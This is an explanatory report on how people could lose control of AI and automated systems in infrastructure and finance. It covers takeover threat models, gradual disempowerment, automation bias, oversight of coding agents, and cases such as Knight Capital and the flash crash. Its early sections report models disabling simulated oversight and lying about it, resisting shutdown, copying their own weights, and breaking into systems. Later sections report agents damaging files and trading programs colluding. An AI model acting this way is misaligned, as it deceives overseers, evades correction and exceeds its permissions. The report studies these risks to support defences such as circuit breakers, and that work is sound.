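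That assessment covers models released up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* differed on situational awareness, finding that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because Uuk and colleagues doubted that existing tests could separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. If models recognise tests, behaving well in one is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

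In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that agents could not operate alone for as long as a takeover would require, but noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a takeover, they would have to operate for far longer while people tried to stop them. In one laboratory study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. But in other tests, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

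An AI system can develop an aim that conflicts with what its developers want, even if nobody intended it to. This is called misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Throughout training, going to that location had also meant collecting the coin, so the rewards had not taught the agent which of the two its developers wanted.

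Strategic deception has the broadest evidence of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assessed. In some experiments, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about this. Some models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. An instruction to succeed at all costs makes such behaviour less surprising. Researchers disagree about whether the behaviour reflects a lasting aim or a pattern copied from training data. These experiments are good evidence that models can act against their developers' intentions, but they do little to show that any model has a stable aim of controlling infrastructure.

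**Access** is the link people have most control over. The International AI Safety Report divides it into how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can use and what its permissions allow. Few British financial firms give agents broad autonomy, and security agencies advise operators not to let language models control equipment directly. Apollo's researchers recommend giving AI systems only the permissions they need. But AI can also reach systems its permissions don't cover, as several models did when they broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026.

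In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe two routes to loss of control. In the first, a power-seeking agent would have to escape its original environment and gather resources on its own. In the second, which they call institutional compromise, an organisation legitimately deploys an agent that then goes beyond its intended limits. They consider the second more urgent to monitor because it requires no capability that AI lacks today.

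**Failure to stop it.** Models that misbehaved in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught, according to the International AI Safety Report. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their methods against a real-world loss of control because nobody had confirmed one. From research that included 14 expert interviews, they also concluded that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions without meaning to. People's ability to stop an AI system could therefore weaken even if AI stopped improving.

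### Losing control without a seizure

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They note that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, each organisation has a sensible reason to replace people, and those that refuse will fall behind their competitors.

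As institutions need people less, people lose bargaining power. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, as do some oil-rich governments that depend little on taxing their citizens. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies can use their wealth to influence politicians, who can then change the law to favour further automation. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even though nobody planned it and every AI system worked as intended.

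Researchers disagree about whether people passively ceding control to AI counts as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it in its definition. The International AI Safety Report calls it "passive" loss of control but discusses related risks under human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues leave it out. Gruetzemacher places gradual disempowerment under accidental loss of control, but it fits poorly there because a circuit breaker has to interrupt a particular process, and gradual disempowerment would be spread across the whole economy.

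The International AI Safety Report contains evidence for the early steps. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both effects are far smaller than a society losing control of its institutions, and the report calls effects on that scale highly speculative.

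A sceptic could object that people would still own the companies and be able to vote. Pensioners keep their property and political influence without working, so usefulness to an employer can't be the only source of power. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows how secure their rights would be if that work were no longer needed.

Gradual change also gives people time to notice and respond, unlike a sudden seizure, but noticing may not be enough. A bank that keeps extra staff for manual work pays the full cost, while the whole country benefits and its competitors save money. Regulators can solve that problem by requiring every bank to keep such staff, provided they act while people still know how to do the work.

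AI could instead strengthen people's control by helping voters understand policy or inspectors check complex equipment. Whether it does depends on who has the best systems and whose instructions those systems follow. Kulveit and colleagues do not show that the outcome must be bad for most people. Their mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for its later steps. An operator can much more easily test the narrower claim that a particular bank or power company can no longer operate without AI, by switching the AI off for a day.

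### The case for slower change

Some experts reject takeover scenarios because they think AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Rapid progress has made doubts about capability harder to defend. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical without assuming that AI will stay weak. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

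They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no comparable check exists for how well someone handled a railway timetable during a storm and a staff shortage.

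Much of this argument fits infrastructure, because operators are slow to replace industrial controllers. But slow adoption protects only against AI that owners choose to connect, and doesn't slow attackers. Adoption can also be faster in some sectors, since a bank can give software new permissions far more quickly than a railway can replace its signals. Competition may also push firms to adopt AI before their safety procedures are ready.

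Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilient infrastructure can absorb a failure and recover from it, for instance because it has spare equipment and staff who have practised manual operation. A bank that can process payments without AI is better protected against misaligned agents, faulty updates and criminals, and it does not have to predict which will come first. Gruetzemacher, who takes takeover scenarios much more seriously, also favours resilience, because it could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore support many of the same precautions.

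### Where the four public claims fit

Only the claim that AI seizes control closely matches the scenario that most of this research addresses. The EU code lists large-scale cyberattacks as a separate systemic risk, because an attacker who uses AI successfully is still in control of it. Many ordinary automation failures also fall outside the strict definitions, because they involve no general-purpose AI or because operators recover within hours.

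| Public claim | Closest research category | When it meets the International AI Safety Report's definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI seizes control | Adversarial, or active, loss of control | When regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Automation fails and nobody can intervene | Accidental loss of control, or a malfunction without misalignment | Only if general-purpose AI is operating outside anyone's control and recovery is extremely costly or impossible |
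| People use AI to attack | Misuse | Only if the attackers also lose control of the AI and nobody can easily regain it |
| Dependence cannot be reversed | Passive loss of control, including gradual disempowerment | Possibly, though the report concentrates on active scenarios |

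## Why human supervisors often cannot step in

A person supervising an automated system can prevent harm only if they can still do the job when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes operators less able to do so. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators then lose the daily practice that once prepared them for difficult cases.

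Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. An experienced operator could move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

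Supervisors who step in also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this. Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank starts to leak, for example, a controller will hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve further, and the operator will see a normal reading until the valve is fully open.

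Even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so watching more closely is not a solution. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper was a short argument and did not measure the size of these effects.

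### Intervention time

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The left side is the intervention time, measured from the start of the fault, which may be well before an alarm sounds. The three example faults below use invented numbers.

| | Program sends duplicate payments | Water tank overfills | Cooling fails in a telephone exchange |
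|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Understand | 60 seconds | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Decide | 15 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Act | 5 seconds | 4 minutes | 90 minutes |
| **Intervention time** | **100 seconds** | **14 minutes** | **3 hours 20 minutes** |
| **Time to harm** | **10 seconds** | **20 minutes** | **8 hours** |

The bank's staff cannot respond in time. Training might halve their response time to 50 seconds, but that is still five times too long, and such delays have been expensive for trading firms. An automatic circuit breaker, such as a cap on payments per second, could act in time. Bainbridge similarly wrote that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

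The water company has six minutes to spare if its alarm works. If the alarm fails and an operator notices the rising level on a routine check after 10 minutes instead of three, the total is 21 minutes and the tank overflows. At the telephone exchange, time is less of a problem than finding a spare cooling unit and someone who knows how to fit it.

Engineers can also lengthen the time to harm. If the bank could cancel any payment for an hour after sending it, the staff's 100 seconds would be ample, although customers would wait longer for their money. An AI agent may shorten the time to harm by doing damage faster than older software could, but a model that correctly explains an alarm could also shorten the response time by saving an operator several minutes of diagnosis.

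### Attention and automation bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested part of Bainbridge's argument. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

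After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths in the alternating group. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. The participants were clearly able to see the failures, but they missed more of them when they had other work to do, as most operators do.

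Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a simulator study published in 1999. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that gave them instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments never were.

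The aid gave no alert for six of the events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six (41%), while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18 (3%). In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions (65%). They did so even though they estimated that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

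Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. All of that advantage came from the 88 events in which the aid worked. In the 12 events where it failed and a supervisor was needed, they responded correctly to fewer than half. An operator who looks only at average performance could therefore conclude that people and automation work well together, and miss how often people fail to correct the machine.

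Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts, beginners and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

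### Taking back control of a car

Driving researchers have measured how long people take to intervene. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or watches a video. When a warning sounds or an obstacle appears, the participant has to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies, covering 4,556 participants, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019).

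The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were a second faster the next time, which suggests that practice helps. Drivers also took longer when they had more time to respond. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long they chose to wait.

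Almost all of these studies used simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded. Those drivers were probably watching the road more closely than someone reading in a simulator.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a system should give, because a few people take far longer than the rest. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for response times, with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. A 7-second warning would give the average driver 4 seconds to spare, but about one driver in 50 would still be too late. Giving everyone much more time also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues report that a very early warning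 can seem like a false alarm, and that takeovers get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long.

Takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first deliberate use of the brake or steering wheel. But drivers can brake promptly without understanding what is in front of them, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites evidence that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe. A few seconds is probably close to the best that any supervisor can do, because drivers can at least see the road, while control-room operators often have to work out from a set of readings which of several faults they are facing.

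### Supervising AI agents

AI agents often ask a person for permission before they act. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in its August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers in an Anthropic experiment caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the classifier at the time, so it had an interest in the comparison. However, the decline within a session fits the older research on attention.

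Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for instance because the user had chosen a mode that allows everything. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

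In a more controlled experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

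Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed visibly, and seeing such a failure made them more careful afterwards. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is very uncertain because there were so few cases, but it suggests that one visible failure does not keep people alert for long.

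Most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on laboratory studies with artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). None of these experiments involved a power grid or a payment system. A professional controller has better training than a student and more to lose, but will also see far fewer faults, and people find rare faults hardest to watch for.

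### How many machines one person can supervise

Companies save little if every machine needs its own supervisor. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

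Suppose a delivery robot can work for nine minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. One person can then supervise 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots. While the supervisor helps one, the other nine keep working, and the first robot needs help again when the supervisor has finished with the tenth.

This works only if the robots' requests don't overlap. If requests arrive at random and take randomly varying times to handle, a standard queueing calculation shows that a robot will wait about two minutes on average before the supervisor gets to it. That wait is part of the intervention time, and it matters much more when the robot is blocking an ambulance than when it is parked on a pavement.

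The formula does not work when one cause affects every machine. If a mobile network fails and all ten robots stop together, the last one waits nine minutes, and avoiding that delay might take nine more supervisors. Robotaxi operators face the same problem when a whole fleet needs help at once. The supervisor also needs time to understand each new situation, which is easy to leave out when measuring interaction time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to the formula, which lowers the number of machines per person, but an average is still a poor guide to the worst day.

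A company that sets its staffing by the formula will seem efficient until such a day comes. It could keep extra people on call or design the machines to wait safely. The same arithmetic applies to one engineer supervising ten AI agents, particularly if all ten run on the same model and so tend to make the same mistake.

### How skills fade

Pilots have worried for decades that relying on the autopilot weakens their manual flying skills, and several accidents have involved crews who mishandled a sudden return to manual flight. In a 2010 study, Matt Ebbatson and colleagues tested 66 professional pilots and found that those who had done more hands-on flying recently tended to control the aircraft better.

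In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues looked more closely at which skills fade by switching off different parts of the automation while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though they rarely practised either. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. In the terms of the inequality, they could still act, but they took longer to understand and decide, or made mistakes in doing so. Pilots who reported following the flight closely while the automation flew had less trouble with these tasks.

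The best-known evidence about AI is the tumour-detection study that the International AI Safety Report cited. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

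Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 such examinations, so their results are harder to dismiss than those of students. But the study was observational, and patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors with AI assistance found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If lost skill alone explained the decline, AI assistance would probably have made up the difference. The study is therefore a good reason to test for skill loss elsewhere, but weak evidence of how quickly it happens.

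To slow such losses, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors can make automation look safer than it is, because they learned their skills by doing the job manually, which their successors won't have done. A programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues already felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" from letting AI write everything.

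### The retirement of fallbacks

A skilled supervisor also needs a fallback to switch to, and Britain is losing two. Fallbacks are expensive to maintain when few people use them, so companies tend to retire them, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

Cash fell from 48% of payments in Britain in 2014 to 9% in 2024, according to the banking trade body UK Finance. If card payments failed for a day, shops and cash machines would have to handle several times their normal volume of notes, and many cash machines would need the same power supply and communications links as the card terminals. Since 2024, regulators have required the largest banks and building societies to maintain reasonable access to cash. However, shops do not have to accept it, and a shop that has stopped taking cash may no longer have a till or float.

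Traditional copper phone lines carry electricity from the exchange, so a simple corded phone keeps working when the power fails at home. A digital landline depends on a router that needs mains power. In 2024 BT, Britain's largest landline provider, postponed the retirement of the old network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, partly to protect vulnerable customers, some of whom rely on alarms that call for help over the phone line. The regulator, Ofcom, expects providers to offer customers who depend on their landline a backup that lasts at least an hour, which is enough for a short power cut but not for a storm that brings down power lines for two days.

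Keeping the old copper network might not be safer. Its equipment is decades old, spare parts are scarce, and the engineers who understand it are retiring. Mobile phones also cover many emergencies that once required a landline, at least while the masts have power. But each old system that is shut down removes an option, and rebuilding a copper network would take years, so dependence can become hard to reverse even if nobody decided to make it permanent.

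### Does a duty of oversight give false assurance?

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence shows people generally cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. A requirement that doesn't work can be worse than none, since it makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

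Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why the decision suits one and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He was writing about decisions such as who receives benefits or bail, but his argument also applies to infrastructure. Assigning a clerk to watch the payment program in the table would satisfy a rule that someone must be on the loop, but it would not stop any duplicate payments. Whether oversight works has become a more pressing question since the EU included a duty of human oversight in its AI Act.

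Supervisors do sometimes catch serious faults, though. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He was right, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov had several minutes, a second source of evidence and enough understanding of the system to doubt it. His case shows that these conditions matter, but not how often supervisors succeed.

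Experimental results are also more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven while still allowing 94% of the necessary ones. The share blocked rises to about 68% without one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly anyone objected to.

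That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, probably because Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, about matters they understood. It would still be a poor result for a power station. People who wrote general rules in advance instead of approving every action reported feeling just as much in control, but they blocked less, mostly because they told the agent to ask them first and then approved what it asked.

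Whether supervisors step in also depends on what they have to judge. Anthropic reports that the same users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted than a line of code is. Experienced users also seem to supervise differently from beginners. In Anthropic's usage data, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, although they approved fewer actions one by one. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have given the agent harder work.

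Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad for infrastructure, where the time available to step in ranges from milliseconds to days. His demand for evidence that oversight works is more defensible. A water company, for example, can simulate faults during drills without warning its operators and record how many they correct before a tank would have overflowed. If they correct only two in ten, the company needs an automatic cut-off, even if its policy requires human oversight.

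## Banking, payments and markets

A bank approves a card payment in a second or two, too quickly for anyone to stop a mistake, but the customer has months to dispute the payment and get it reversed. In financial markets, by contrast, a completed trade is usually final and prices can collapse within minutes.

### What happens when someone pays

When a customer taps a card to buy a £40 jacket, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which forwards it through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. The customer's bank uses fixed rules to check that the card is genuine and that the account has enough money. Banks call this step authorisation.

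During authorisation, a trained model compares the purchase with the customer's past spending and with known frauds, and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold that the bank has set, software declines the payment or asks for more proof of identity.

Clearing usually follows that evening. The shop's bank submits the day's purchases, and the network calculates what each bank owes the others. If one bank's customers spent £10 million at shops that use a second bank, and the second bank's customers spent £9 million at shops that use the first, the first bank owes only the £1 million difference. The banks pay these net amounts in settlement, typically a working day or so later. Clearing and settlement are mostly arithmetic on agreed records, so a trained model would be of little use.

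| Stage | What decides | How people can reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Fixed rules | Staff correct the account, and the customer pays another way in the meantime |
| Fraud scoring | A trained model and a threshold, usually with no person | Staff lift the block, or refund a fraud that the model missed |
| Clearing | Fixed rules | The customer disputes the purchase, often for up to 120 days |
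| Settlement | Fixed rules | The banks make another payment in the opposite direction |

Bank transfers are harder to reverse. In Britain they usually arrive within seconds. To recover the money, the sender's bank has to ask the recipient's bank to return it, and a thief may already have moved it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a transfer for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives staff time to investigate but delays some honest payments.

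A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. It was their last survey to count uses of AI rather than firms. The Stack reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decisions, and that about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people handling critical or ambiguous cases.

The answer also depends on each survey's definition of autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the British regulators' 2026 survey. A fraud model that blocks cards by itself could count as autonomous because no person approves each block, or as rule-bound because a person chose the threshold. More worryingly,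 only around half of the British firms reported monitoring their AI systems continuously, according to DIGIT, although 94% had an AI policy.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that did not involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the fault in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

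Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg once the function had filled the customer's order. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

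In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to handle certain orders from small investors. Each of these orders carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that told the program to use the new code. The programmers intended to delete an old function called Power Peg, so they reused the flag that had once switched it on. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

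When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff could have caught the fault before it did any damage. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

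The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in the first second, before any supervisor could have reacted. An automatic cut-off could have prevented almost the whole loss, though it would also have stopped Knight's healthy trading until someone found the fault. Knight's staff also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system.

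### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in an afternoon, then recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, traced the fall to one large sale.

An investment firm set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

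contracts sold this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and the program sold more as the volume rose. For example, if 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If traders resold contracts to one another until the volume reached 100,000, it would sell 9,000, even though demand had not grown.

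The regulators found that high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic rule at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The pause interrupted the feedback, though it was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and some shares traded for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

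The firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months, using people as well as programs that took account of price. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The 6 May sale may not have been the only cause of the crash. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on that day, and researchers still disagree about how much the sale and his orders each contributed.

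### What regulators changed

US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares within weeks of the crash. In 2013 they replaced these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The permitted gap is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

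Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash narrowly missed. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest, so the current 7% threshold would have stopped trading.

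A third change was the SEC's market access rule of November 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that automatically block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case under it, according to the SEC. Knight's controls checked orders before they entered the faulty program but not after they left it. In 2014, the SEC added rules on testing and backup systems for exchanges and clearing houses, but these did not cover brokers such as Knight.

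Circuit breakers can also make panic worse. China introduced one on 4 January 2016, and it halted trading that day and again on 7 January. Investors apparently rushed to sell before another halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

### Models that sell together

The flash crash began with one crude program, but central bankers now worry about many sophisticated programs making the same decision. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve made a similar argument in November about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

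Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about five will sell each day, and there will almost never be a day when more than a dozen sell. If they all use the same model and the same data, all 100 will sell on about five days in 100, and none will sell on the other days. The average is five sellers a day in both cases. A fund that tests only its own model will see the same 5% either way, so it cannot detect the risk that all the funds will sell at once.

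Real funds fall between these extremes. They have different aims, data and limits, and two funds can give the same model different instructions. They also make similar trades without AI. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that many hedge funds pursue similar strategies in government bonds and their sales contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs.

Bank deposits could be vulnerable in the same way. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. These were people reacting to bad news, using ordinary banking websites and apps. If many customers let AI agents move their savings at the first sign of trouble, a bank might have minutes rather than hours to respond, even though each agent would be doing what its owner wanted.

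### Trading agents that learn to collude

Programs can also learn to collude without being told to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020) by simulating two competing sellers, each with a simple learning program that set its prices. The programs could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and each received only its own profit as feedback.

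profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached gains between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable.

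In the main experiment, the gain fell as competition increased, from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The programs also needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on a strategy. That is far too many to run with real customers, though a company could train a program in simulation first.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji later found that trading programs colluded in simulated financial markets. Each program held back from trading heavily on its information, which kept prices from adjusting and left more profit for all of them. If the price revealed that one had traded more heavily, the others retaliated. In noisier markets, the programs reached a similar result without the threat of retaliation. Programs that lost money on a bold trade through bad luck stopped making such trades, and because they all learned in the same way, they all became cautious.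 Such collusion is difficult to address under competition law, which usually looks for an agreement between people.

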